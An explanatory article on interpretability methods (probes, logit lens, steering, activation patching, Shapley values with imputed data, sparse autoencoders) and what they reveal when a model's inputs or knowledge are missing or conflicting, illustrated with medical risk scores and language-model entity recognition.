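# Can an AI's internal reasoning be inspected or explained when its data are incomplete or contradictory?

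## What it means to inspect or explain a model's reasoning

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its answer. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and some medical risk scores, turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a sequence of layers, each computing a new list from the previous one. Researchers call the list at any one layer an activation. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers into an output, such as the probability that a patient has an infection or the probability of each possible next word in a sentence.

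Language models work on word pieces, or tokens. Each token starts out as a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, the attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms the vector at each position separately. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. A final multiplication turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 possible tokens, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

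Developers choose such a network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules it follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights so that the outputs fit the training data better. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. These mechanisms can be strange. For example, one small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) using Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

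A model's internal numbers are usually harder to interpret than to obtain. Anyone who has the weights can print every activation the model computes, but a list of 1,600 numbers comes without labels. The weights are also unlabeled, and they hold whatever the model learned about the world in training. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) uses the common name for this store, parametric memory, to distinguish it from information in the prompt.

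### Kinds of gap and conflict

A model can lack information in its input or in its weights. An input value may be missing, as when a hospital record lacks a blood test result and a program fills in an estimate, which statisticians call imputation. Or the input may be complete but the weights contain nothing relevant to it, as when a user asks about a person who never appeared in the training data.

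In a knowledge conflict, two sources available to the model support different answers. The prompt can contradict what the model learned in training (its parametric memory), for example if it includes a document with the claim that grass is purple. Parametric memory can also contradict itself. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such cases in *Where Knowledge Collides* by training language models on pairs of biographies that describe the same fictional person but differ in one fact, such as the university they attended. Two parts of the input can also contradict each other, as when a search returns two articles with different dates for the same event.

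The remedies differ too. If a blood test is missing, the remedy is to run it, and if a name is unknown, the remedy is to search for it or admit ignorance. If two articles conflict, more text of the same sort may not help, and somebody has to find out which one is wrong.

### Why the output cannot tell ignorance from conflict

It is hard to choose the remedy from the answer alone, as a short calculation with log-odds shows. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 0 corresponds to 50%, +3 to about 95% and −3 to about 5%. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up.

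Suppose a model starts from even odds that a patient has an infection. One test result contributes +3 and another contributes −3, so the sum is 0 and the model outputs 50%. If the model has no test results for another patient, the sum is also 0 and the output is again 50%. The model therefore gives the same output when there is strong evidence on both sides as when there is no evidence.

Summary statistics of the output do not distinguish the two patients. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, depends only on the probabilities, so it is one bit for both. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) notes that, in networks that count the evidence for each class, entropy does not show whether uncertainty comes from missing or conflicting evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives a two-class example in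 which evidence counts of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both yield even odds. It calls the first case "vacuity", a lack of evidence, and the second "dissonance", a conflict in the evidence.

The two patients' probabilities diverge when the evidence changes. If the −3 turns out to be a laboratory error, the first patient's probability rises from 50% to 95%, while the second patient has nothing to retract. Coin tosses show a related difference. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, compare one head in two tosses with twenty heads in forty. An observer with no initial view of the coin who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses predicts heads with probability (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is 0.5 in both cases. One more head moves the first prediction to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

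Some researchers design models whose output separates missing evidence from conflicting evidence. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a light bulb that is on or off. Ordinary probability divides all its weight between the two states. Dempster–Shafer theory, another mathematical treatment of evidence, can also put weight on "on or off" as a whole, and this weight measures ignorance. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) applies the theory to image and text classifiers. The ignorance weight rose with disagreement among human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.278 on 10,000 images and 0.346 on 1,514 sentence pairs. Plain entropy had a higher correlation on the sentence pairs, at 0.390. For the images, the rule for combining evidence also adds conflict to the ignorance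 weight, so a high value can still come from either missing or conflicting evidence.

Most models have no such output, which is the main reason to look inside them. The +3 and the −3 may still exist as separate quantities before the network adds them. In logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of inputs, an analyst can read off both terms directly. Feature attribution extends this to complicated models by dividing an output among the inputs, most famously with Shapley values. Many language models write out reasoning before an answer, called a chain of thought, but this text is also output and may leave out what produced the answer.

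The evidence is mixed on whether deep networks internally distinguish missing information from conflicting evidence. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared activations on closely matched prompts that induced different forms of uncertainty without naming them, then decoded the differences into vocabulary. Missing information produced words such as "cannot" and "unable", while conflicting evidence produced different ones, such as "controversial" and "contentious". Braun and colleagues present this as a preliminary probe, and a word like "controversial" may partly reflect the topic of the prompts.

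Li and colleagues showed nine open-weight language models 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as counts, and measured how much additional tosses changed the models' estimates. An ideal observer would give the original tosses the same weight as 64 new ones in either form. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when they were written out and 9 to 151 when they were summarised. Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text each time to recover the weight of that evidence. Their support for this is behavioural, and no one has traced the mechanism. If they are right, part of what an analyst hopes to find in the activations is only in the prompt.

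### Presence, use and coverage

Claims about a model's internal reasoning often conflate three questions: whether someone can recover a given piece of information from the activations, whether the model uses that information to produce its answer, and whether the proposed explanation covers enough of the computation to explain the decision.

A model can contain information that does not affect its decision. Suppose a model predicts infection from a patient's temperature and also receives the name of the hospital. An analyst may be able to recover the hospital's name perfectly from every layer, making it what researchers would call decodable, even if the prediction would be the same for any hospital. An explanation that mentioned the hospital would then describe something present in the model but misstate the reason for the prediction. Each of the common inspection tools answers only some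 of the questions about what information a model contains and how that information affects its decisions.

**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, suppose an analyst has 2,000 patient notes, half of them about smokers. The analyst runs the model on each note, saves one activation per note, trains the probe to predict the label "smoker" from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and tests it on notes held back from training. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the information, but a probe can also score well by memorising particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which the researcher gives each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels just as well, its accuracy on the real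 labels is little evidence about the concept. Probes also don't show whether the model uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues recommend them only for generating hypotheses, because a property can correlate with an activation that has no causal connection to the output.

A probe's weights do not solve this problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into the features of a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary. Removing features chosen by taking their activation statistics into account changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed it only about a third as often.

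The **logit lens** decodes the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the last, using the model's own final multiplication. This gives a provisional next word for each layer, so the analyst can watch an answer form without an extra classifier. When GPT-2 processes a text that breaks off after the "aut" of "autoregressive", an intermediate layer decodes to "oreceptor" and a later one to the correct "oregressive". Early layers often produce gibberish, and a variant called the tuned lens improves the output by adding a trained correction for each layer. Sharkey and colleagues explain that the logit lens captures only an activation's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers. A word that appears at layer 20 may also vanish by layer 30. The lens therefore shows that a word is present in a form close to the output, but cannot by itself establish that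 the final answer depended on it.

An analyst can also change a model's activations while it runs. **Steering** does this by adding a multiple of a direction, which is a line in activation space along which some property varies. Shih and colleagues found a direction for stated authority by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that state a claim as definite and on prompts that report it as an unverified rumour. They then gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, rumours that contradicted what it had learned in training, such as the claim that grass is purple. The unedited model went along with the rumour 14% of the time. When they added the authority direction at one layer, at four times its original length, the figure rose to 76%. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect.

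This shows that the direction can change the answer, but it does not show that the unedited model ever relies on it, since a strong enough push may work through a route the model does not normally take. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and the evidence in a prompt as two ways of shifting one underlying belief. In Li and colleagues' summary, steering adds a constant to the log-odds. In the infection example, the analyst has added a +3 that no test supports. Such an edit can be fragile. Li and colleagues edited the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models once to steer them towards a prediction about a coin. Sixteen new tosses largely undid the edit, but an irrelevant passage of the same length did not. In a third, larger model, the edit lasted about as well as a prediction formed from real tosses.

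Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the matching activation from another run, so the inserted values are ones the model produced itself. The standard toy example uses the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The analyst copies one activation from the Italian run into the French run and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the answer depends on information carried by that activation. Patching can only test what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that this swap reveals nothing about the components that make the answer a city, because both runs share them. Ablation, a cruder method, deletes an activation or sets it to zero, which can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation.

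### When the tests disagree

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied probing, removal and patching to one task with a known solution. They trained very small two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A probe could also read a related quantity, the current depth of nesting, from the residual stream. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions it had found did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing position to its opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link reduced it by 1 point. In the patching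 experiments, restoring the correct activation just after the second layer's attention step repaired every answer, but restoring it just before that step repaired none.

Further tests in the same paper indicate that depth and distance do help determine where the attention goes. The secure finding is only that the model did not need depth in the particular directions where the probe had found it.

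A probe's failure to find information is also poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at an object's position could change the predicted count even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, the probes recovered the count well, but patching had no effect.

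Coverage is the hardest of the three questions. An analyst might find the +3 in the infection example, patch it, see the output change, and report that a positive test drives the decision. The intervention would be sound and the report true, but a reader relying on the report would predict 95% where the model outputs 50%. To guard against this, researchers often propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections thought to produce the behaviour. Some draw it as an attribution graph, a map of which internal features feed which. Researchers then check how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour, whether it contains unnecessary parts, and whether anything outside it also matters.

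Even a good result can be partial, as the authority experiment shows. After their steering test, Shih and colleagues swapped only the naturally occurring values along the authority direction between matched prompts, at each of eight layers in turn. The swap reproduced 68% of the effect of stated authority in a Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model, while random swaps reproduced almost none. The direction therefore helps determine whether each model follows the prompt or its memory, but about 70% of the effect in the OLMo model is still unexplained.

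## A patient record with missing values

Many medical models calculate a patient's risk from a table of measurements, and these tables often have empty cells. A laboratory may lose a sample, or a doctor may never order a test. Most models need a number in every cell, so a program fills in an estimate before the model runs. A later explanation of why the model rated the patient as high-risk will usually treat that estimate as if it had been measured.

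### Shapley values and absent inputs

The standard way to divide a prediction among its inputs comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for splitting a team's winnings according to what each player adds. For a risk model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Let *p* be the number of inputs, let *S* be a group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is

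φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

where |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S* and the sum runs over every possible *S*. The second bracket measures how much the prediction changes when input *i* joins the group. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding input *i*, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive. The values of all the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the prediction with no inputs at all.

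This formula needs predictions from incomplete inputs, even if the patient's record is complete. Most models cannot run with an input left out, so an analyst has to choose how to represent an absent input. Under the marginal rule, the analyst replaces it with values drawn from the whole population and averages the resulting predictions. Under the conditional rule, the analyst draws only from patients who match this one on the inputs already in the group. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice materially affects the results and that researchers have not settled which rule is better.

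For example, suppose a model computes a risk score of 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are findings coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of all patients have each finding, so both averages are 0.5 and the expected score when neither finding is known is 2.5. Suppose also that the two findings agree in 90% of patients. A patient with both findings scores 5. Under the marginal rule, *a* contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and *b* contributes 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. Under the conditional rule, knowing that *a* is 1 raises the expected value of *b* to 0.9, so some of *b*'s contribution is assigned to *a*, and the contributions become 1.2 and 1.3, which also add up to 2.5.

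Suppose that another patient has *a* = 1 but nobody measured *b*. The rest of the example uses the marginal rule. If a program fills in the average of 0.5, *b* contributes 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and the score is 3.5. If the program instead predicts *b* from *a* and fills in 0.9, *b* contributes 3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.2 and the score is 4.7. In both cases, *a* contributes 1. With the second method, the explanation therefore ranks *b*, which nobody measured, above *a*, the only finding in the record. The program also calculated the 0.9 from *a*, so the combined contribution of 2.2 comes entirely from *a*.

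Both explanations describe the model's arithmetic correctly, because the model did receive 0.5 in one case and 0.9 in the other. They are less reliable as statements about the patient. The true value of *b* is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its contribution is either +1.5 or −1.5. Its mean contribution is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2, which matches the contribution of the filled-in value, 0.9. But the standard deviation is also 0.9, and using a single filled-in value reduces it to zero. Filling in 0.9 also produces a score of 4.7, which no real patient can have, since a patient with *a* = 1 scores either 5 or 2.

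### How much the filling method matters

The effect of a gap depends partly on why the value is missing. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" if every value is equally likely to be missing, for example because a laboratory drops tubes by accident. Data are "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values, as when doctors order a test less often for younger patients. They are "missing not at random" if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when the sickest patients are too weak to complete a breathing test. Standard methods for filling gaps can give misleading results in this last case, because patients with measurements differ from those without them in ways the data do not show.

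In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case by deleting values completely at random from full datasets. They proved that in linear regression with one input, any cell that holds the training average has a Shapley value of exactly 0, as in the example above. Analysts usually measure an input's overall importance by averaging the size of its Shapley values across patients, so each cell filled with the training average lowers the measured importance. Gaps in the training data can also raise or lower the slope that the regression learns.

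Vo and colleagues deleted between 20% and 80% of the values in four datasets: California house prices (20,640 records), diabetes (768), handwritten digits (60,000 images) and types of glass (214). They compared six methods of filling the gaps. The simplest inserts the average. MICE predicts each incomplete column from the others by regression, DIMV uses a formula for normally distributed data, missForest uses decision trees, SOFT-IMPUTE fits a simple pattern to the whole table, and GAIN is a neural network. They also tested XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees that accepts empty cells without filling. For each approach, they measured the prediction error and the distance between the Shapley values and those of a linear regression on the complete data.

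The table shows the results of Vo and colleagues for California house prices, as mean squared errors averaged over ten runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Prediction error, 20% missing | Shapley error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | Shapley error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| MICE | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
| DIMV | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
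| missForest | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| SOFT-IMPUTE | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.254 | 0.106 |
| GAIN | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.293 | 0.151 |
| XGBoost, no filling | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |

With 20% of the values missing, missForest gave the best predictions, but DIMV's Shapley values were closest to those from the complete data. Median income replaced latitude as the most important feature under every method for handling the missing values.

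XGBoost had the lowest prediction error with 80% of the values missing and the highest Shapley error throughout, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the reference values came from a linear model. A tree-based model's Shapley values would differ from them even with no data missing. XGBoost also learns which way to send a record at each branch when the relevant cell is empty, so a gap can itself influence the prediction. With 40% of the values missing, some empty income cells had Shapley values of about 1.6, which may accurately reflect how the model handled them.

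The other datasets show that a trade-off between prediction and explanation is common but does not always occur. On the digits, missForest restored the missing values most accurately and also had the lowest Shapley error at every rate of missing data. On the diabetes data, the six filling methods performed similarly, with Shapley errors between 0.048 and 0.058 even when 80% of the values were missing.

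Baysal Erez, Flokstra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different models in *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability*, a Dutch-Belgian conference paper. They deleted 10%, 50% or 70% of the training values from three datasets: 106 appendicitis cases with 7 features, 73 lung cases with 325 features, and 150 iris flowers with 4 features. They filled the gaps with seven methods, trained random forests (another model made of decision trees) on the results, and repeated everything five times.

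Filling in missing values more accurately did not always make predictions more accurate. With 70% of the values missing completely at random from the two datasets with few features, SOFT-IMPUTE restored the deleted values best, but the forests trained on its output were the least accurate, at 82%. A small neural network restored the values worst, but its output led to the most accurate forests, at 90%. To explain the forests, Baysal Erez and colleagues also trained a single readable decision tree to imitate each one. GAIN and a regression method called ICE, rather than the neural network, came closest to the results on complete data. Filling with the average distorted the Shapley values most when the data were missing not at random.

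These differences are based on very few cases. The appendicitis test set had about 21 patients, so misclassifying one more patient lowers accuracy by nearly five percentage points. The study is better evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the goal than that any particular method is best.

### Keeping the uncertainty

Multiple imputation shows the spread that a single filled-in value hides. The analyst creates several completed tables, filling each gap with a plausible value that can vary between tables. For the patient with *a* = 1, ten tables might contain *b* = 1 nine times and *b* = 0 once. This gives nine contributions of +1.5 and one of −1.5, so the average is 1.2 but the sign is uncertain. Statisticians use Rubin's rules to turn such results into a confidence interval, combining the uncertainty within each table with the variation between tables.

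Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested whether the resulting confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should. A 95% interval should contain it in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study, and the actual share is called coverage. They generated 1,000 records at a time from two known formulas, one linear and one nonlinear, and removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values under each of the three types of missingness. They filled the gaps either once, using the average or missForest, or repeatedly, using two versions of MICE that produced 10, 20 or 40 completed tables depending on how much was missing. They then trained models on resampled data, calculated intervals for three measures of importance, including Shapley values, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The reference values came from 10,000 runs with no missing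 data.

Single imputation made the intervals too narrow, and their coverage for Shapley values was poor. Filling gaps with the average did particularly badly. Its intervals for one measure, the loss of accuracy when an analyst shuffles an input, shrank as more data went missing, which made the results look more certain. Multiple imputation brought coverage close to 95% in most settings. It was less dependable when the data were missing not at random, and one version of MICE performed worse for Shapley values under the nonlinear formula. Even with complete data, coverage was poor unless the calculation allowed for the overlap between resampled datasets.

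Golchian and Wright also deleted 40% of the values from a dataset of 1,599 red wines. The error in predicting a wine's quality was 0.41 with the complete data, 0.42 when MICE filled the gaps and 0.48 when the average did. Using the average reduced accuracy somewhat, but it made alcohol, the most important input, seem far less important than it was. A team that checked only its model's accuracy could easily miss this distortion.

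Multiple imputation does not correct estimates that are wrong on average. Li and colleagues studied this problem for hospitals that pool their records when some never perform certain tests and so lack whole columns of data. In their simulation, one site had 300 complete records with ten inputs, and three others each had 2,000 records but lacked two inputs. For a linear model, filling the gaps with the average and pooling all the records gave Shapley values with little random variation (a variance of 0.008) but a large systematic error (a squared bias of 0.111). Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) gave almost the same figures, 0.008 and 0.112.

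The design of the simulation probably explains part of that similarity. The inputs at each site were statistically independent, so MICE had almost no information for predicting a missing value. In the California data, where inputs such as latitude and longitude are related, MICE produced less than half the Shapley error that filling in the average did when 20% of the values were missing.

Li and colleagues propose FUSHAP, a method that avoids filling in missing values. It calculates Shapley values at the complete site, then uses the complete records to learn to predict each record's influence on those values from only the inputs that an incomplete site has. It corrects the Shapley values using the difference between the average predictions at the two sites. In the linear simulation, this reduced the squared bias to 0.003, though the variance was higher, at 0.049. The total error was less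 than half that of either filling method. The method needs a reasonable number of complete records and performed poorly with only 100. It also estimates the importance of inputs across a population, so it cannot show what a missing test would have contributed for an individual patient.

### Explaining a prediction without filling the gap

If the model accepts empty cells but they are filled in for the explanation, the explainer analyses a different record from the one the model received. To avoid this, Cinquini, Giannotti and colleagues adapted a popular explainer called LIME in *Handling Missing Values in Local Post-hoc Explainability*. LIME generates thousands of artificial records similar to the patient's, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. The adapted version, LIMEMV, leaves some cells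 empty in the artificial records, at about the same rate as in the original data, and replaces the linear model with a decision tree that can handle gaps. The explanation can therefore assign importance to an input whose value is missing.

In one example from a census dataset, Cinquini and colleagues removed a person's age and family relationship and compared the explanations before and after. With ordinary LIME and a filled-in value, the importance of age changed from −0.14 to −0.58. With LIMEMV it changed only from 0.023 to 0.025. This small change is not clear evidence of success, because LIMEMV gave age almost no importance even before the values were removed. The two methods also gave opposite signs for age's effect on the prediction when no data were missing, and the stability of their explanations cannot show which was right.

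Across seven datasets, LIMEMV was best at keeping the importance of the non-missing inputs unchanged. When whole explanations from before and after deletion were compared, LIMEMV did better on three datasets by one measure of similarity and on four by another, and LIME with a filling method did better on the rest. All the values were missing completely at random, so the experiment does not cover tests that doctors skipped for a reason.

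The explanation is also uncertain when the population it compares the patient with is not fully known. In the example above, *b* = 1 contributes 1.5 because the average of *b* is 0.5. If the hospital knows only that the average is between 0.4 and 0.6, the contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues) proposes reporting such ranges instead of a single number.

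The order of importance can also change. Cifuentes and colleagues consider a model with three yes-or-no inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, that accepts a case if at most one of them is "yes". Suppose the case has three "no" answers, and that in the population half answer "yes" to *x* and half to *y*. If three quarters answer "yes" to *z*, then *z* is the most important input, with a Shapley value of 0.25 against 0.19 for each of the others. If only a quarter do, *z* is the least important, at 0.08 against 0.15. The model and the case are the same both times, but a "no" to *z* is more informative in a population where most people say "yes".

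For independent yes-or-no inputs, the highest and lowest possible Shapley values always occur when each population share is at one end of its range, so an analyst can find them by checking every combination of endpoints. Eight inputs require 256 checks, and each additional input doubles the number. Cifuentes and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. They applied the approach to 20 records of California housing data, simplified to yes-or-no inputs. When they estimated the population shares from repeated samples of 6.4% of the data, the three most important inputs could still change for 4 of the 20 records.

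A doctor may care less about the exact contribution of a missing test than about whether to order it. In *Missing Value Uncertainty*, Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues distinguish soft confidence, the probability that the prediction is correct, from hard confidence, the probability that the prediction would stay the same if someone collected the missing values.

Suppose the hospital treats every patient with a score above 3. The patient with *a* = 1 and *b* unknown has a true score of 5 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the hard confidence in treatment is 90%. With a threshold of 1.5, it would be 100%, and the test could not change the decision. With a threshold of 4.8, the hospital would withhold treatment because the filled-in score is 4.7. An explanation of that score would not show that there is a 90% chance the complete record would call for treatment.

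To estimate hard confidence, Burnett and colleagues first train a model on complete data. They then hide parts of each training example and train a second network to predict, from what remains, the range of outputs the first model might give for the complete example. They check the result by grouping predictions with similar hard confidence and counting how many stay the same when they restore the hidden values. On small photographs with random patches missing, the estimated confidence was off by about 5 percentage points on average. When they filled the patches with average values and ignored the uncertainty, the error was about 65 points.

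Burnett and colleagues have tested the method on images and synthetic data, but not yet on patient records with missing values. It requires complete training examples, which hospitals often lack, and it gives no reason for a prediction. However, it can show a doctor when an explanation might change after one more test, which a list of Shapley values cannot.

### A readable model without the treatment

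People can read some models directly, without a separate explainer. A generalised additive model has one curve for each input and adds up their heights to get the risk. A doctor can see from the heart-rate curve how much a rate of 110 adds to the risk. An explainable boosting machine is a modern version that builds the curves from many small decision trees. Baysal Erez and colleagues included one in their comparison.

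Filled-in values can visibly distort these curves. Suppose a hospital records heart rate mainly for patients who look unwell, and a program fills the gaps with the average, 85 beats per minute. The data contain 50 patients with a measured rate near 85, of whom 5 died, and 300 patients with a filled-in rate of 85, of whom 6 died. The death rate is 10% among the measured patients but only about 3% (11 of 350) when the two groups are combined, so the curve may dip sharply at 85. A reader might conclude that 85 is much safer than 80 or 90, unless they knew it was the average and suspected the filling method. Baysal Erez and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2023) that used explainable boosting machines this way to reveal hazards of different filling methods in several medical datasets and to help users judge whether values were missing completely at random.

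Reading the whole model does not help if the data omit something important for every patient. In the best-known example, from pneumonia research in the 1990s, a program trained on hospital records learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and found the same pattern in an additive model. The rule matched the records because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate below that of other patients. The model had no input for this treatment, so the benefit appeared as an effect of asthma.

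Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die on an ordinary ward. Of patients with asthma, 15% would die there but only 6% would die in intensive care. If all patients with asthma go to intensive care, the records show a 6% death rate for them and 10% for the others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would choose the patients with asthma and remove the care that lowered their death rate.

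Filling in missing values could not have fixed this, because the records had no treatment column. Even a complete treatment column would not have been enough if every patient with asthma had received intensive care, because the effect of the disease could not then be separated from the effect of the treatment. Caruana and colleagues suggested that experts could correct or remove the asthma term by hand, which is possible in an additive model because each term is separate. But they had to know how hospitals treated asthma to recognize that the term needed correcting.

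## A question about a name the model does not know

An empty cell in a hospital table is easy to see, but a language model has no such cell for a person who never appeared in its training data, and it can always produce a next word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with the name of a sport, so a guess was a reasonable continuation. When they asked the same question in chat format, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

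The apology comes from fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant and to admit ignorance. To admit ignorance about Michael Batkin but not about Michael Jordan, the model needs an internal signal that differs between the two names.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation rarely reveal such a signal. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with a dictionary of features, which are directions in activation space that often match one concept each. Ordinary autoencoders often compress their input into a shorter list of numbers, but a sparse autoencoder can use a longer list, with only a few numbers allowed to be non-zero for any one input (*Position*, 2025).

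Let *x* be the activation. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and sets every result below a learned threshold to zero. The remaining numbers measure how strongly each feature is present. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds everything up to get *x̂*, an approximate copy of *x*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

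The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds a fixed amount λ for every feature in use. Suppose 50 features copy an activation with an error of 10, and ten more would reduce the error to 9. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 20 and 21, so training favours using 50 features. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 12.5 and 12, so it favours using 60. Researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is active, rather than specifying the concepts in advance.

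### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on every layer of Gemma 2, its open-weight model family. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models to complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

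Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that this method mislabels some names. A model may correctly guess a few facts about a player it has no information on, or have a lot of information on a film but lack the particular facts tested. "Unknown" therefore means that the model answered wrongly, not that the name was absent from its training data. As a check, they tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles and the features for known names less often, although some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text.

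To find those features, Ferrando and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for unknown names is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do. For example, a feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked the features by the lowest of their four scores, which ruled out features that worked only for films, for instance. They also excluded features that were often active on random text.

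The scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best feature for unknown names activated on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the best feature for known names activated on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. They added the unknown-name direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, at about twice the length of the activation. The model then refused to answer almost every question. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when they added the known-name direction. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

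The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, before any fine-tuning. Since the same directions affected whether the chat version refused, fine-tuning probably connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. The attention step in each layer consists of several units called heads. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching and found that early heads gather a name into its last token. They also found that later heads fetch facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Two of these later heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

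The model's answers are still unreliable when someone asks it directly what it knows. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### Attribution graphs and refusal by default

Separation scores compare many names at once, whereas an attribution graph traces which features produced one word of one answer. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features as a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike an autoencoder, which copies an activation, a transcoder imitates a computation, in this case the step in each layer that transforms the vector at each position separately.

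For each prompt, the researchers recorded the active features and calculated how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. They added "error nodes" for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce, removed the minor connections, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

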